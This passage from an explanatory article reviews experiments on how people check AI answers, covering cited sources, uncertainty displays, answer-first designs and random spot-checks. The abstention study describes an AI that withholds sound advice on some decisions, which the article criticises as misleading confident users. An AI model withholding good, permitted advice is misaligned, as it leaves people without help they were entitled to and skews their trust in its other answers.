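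People may not open the sources an AI cites, though. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. They varied several features of the answers at once and asked people which answers they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. People were more likely to verify answers they already doubted.

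Checking an answer less because it cites a good source is reasonable if the source supports the answer. But a respected name beside a claim may reassure people who never open the page, as the name of a real journal might have done for the 27%. The experiment measured what people said they would do, so the effect on their actual checking is uncertain.

### Showing doubt or saying nothing

A chatbot could instead show where its answer is uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words that was redder where the model was less certain.

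None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, and less confident in their own answers. People seem to have used the scores as a substitute for checking, although the same model produced both the answers and the scores.

Plain words may work better than detailed displays. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes another experiment that compared several designs. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced over-reliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on the right answers. Simple disclaimers that stayed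 on the screen could be effective, which is a better result than the medical students' trial would suggest.

A system can also decline to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions. Participants answered each one themselves before seeing any advice. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups then received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

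People who rated their financial skills highly switched in response to 53.3% of the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given it. Everyone else switched in response to 68.1% of the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of comparing every recommendation with their own judgement.

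The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it was never a mistake. But each decision had two good options, and when a participant had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other, so some switches gained nothing. Silence is useful only on questions the system would get wrong, but the researchers chose the silences at random and told participants that the AI spoke when its input would be beneficial. A real system that did this would withhold good advice and make confident users trust the rest for no good reason.

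### Making people answer first

Some tools make users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists it, along with delaying the advice, among strategies for reducing over-reliance. It adds that researchers have mostly tested such strategies on decisions with right and wrong answers, and less on tasks like writing, where people don't want interruptions.

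Answering first doesn't protect people against a persuasive chatbot. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students recorded their answers in advance, and many still gave up correct ones. Answering first may also make people too stubborn. The medical students gave the advice a weight of only 0.15, about half the average of 0.30 in earlier research, and the people confident in their financial skills often kept their own choice when the AI recommended something else. Everyone in those two studies answered first, so neither can show whether that was the cause.

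The tenant should therefore treat her first note as a record of what she thought, not as a position to defend. Writing "I don't know" is especially useful because it commits her to nothing. A tool could also ask her a question, such as "When was your building finished?", instead of giving a verdict. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an answer improved their ability to spot flawed claims.

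### Keeping the habit when the answers are usually right

Illingworth points out that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. By the cost rule, they are partly right to stop, because a more accurate chatbot gives them less reason to check any one answer. If the chatbot's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, checking an answer with $20 at stake then saves 8 cents on average, which isn't worth the time.

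A person who stops checking a chatbot's answers no longer learns how often it is wrong. If it gets worse at rent law after an update, she will go on assuming the old error rate. Occasional checks of unimportant answers can therefore be worthwhile even when each one takes more effort than it saves, because they show how often the important answers need checking.

These checks should be random. Knor and colleagues found that people choose to verify what they already doubt, so they will tend to miss errors that look right. The tenant could roll a die after each answer she plans to use and trace the source whenever she rolls a six. If she traces 30 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, so she should keep checking anything that could cost her $400. A housing office could learn more by checking more answers this way. If its staff traced ten random answers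 a week for three months and found no errors in 130, the error rate would probably be below 2.5%.

Staff will also need a reason to keep checking. Payment and feedback helped in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so the manager could give her staff time for the checks and share the results with them each week. If the same error came up twice, she could post a specific warning about it beside the chatbot, such as "Ask when the building was finished."
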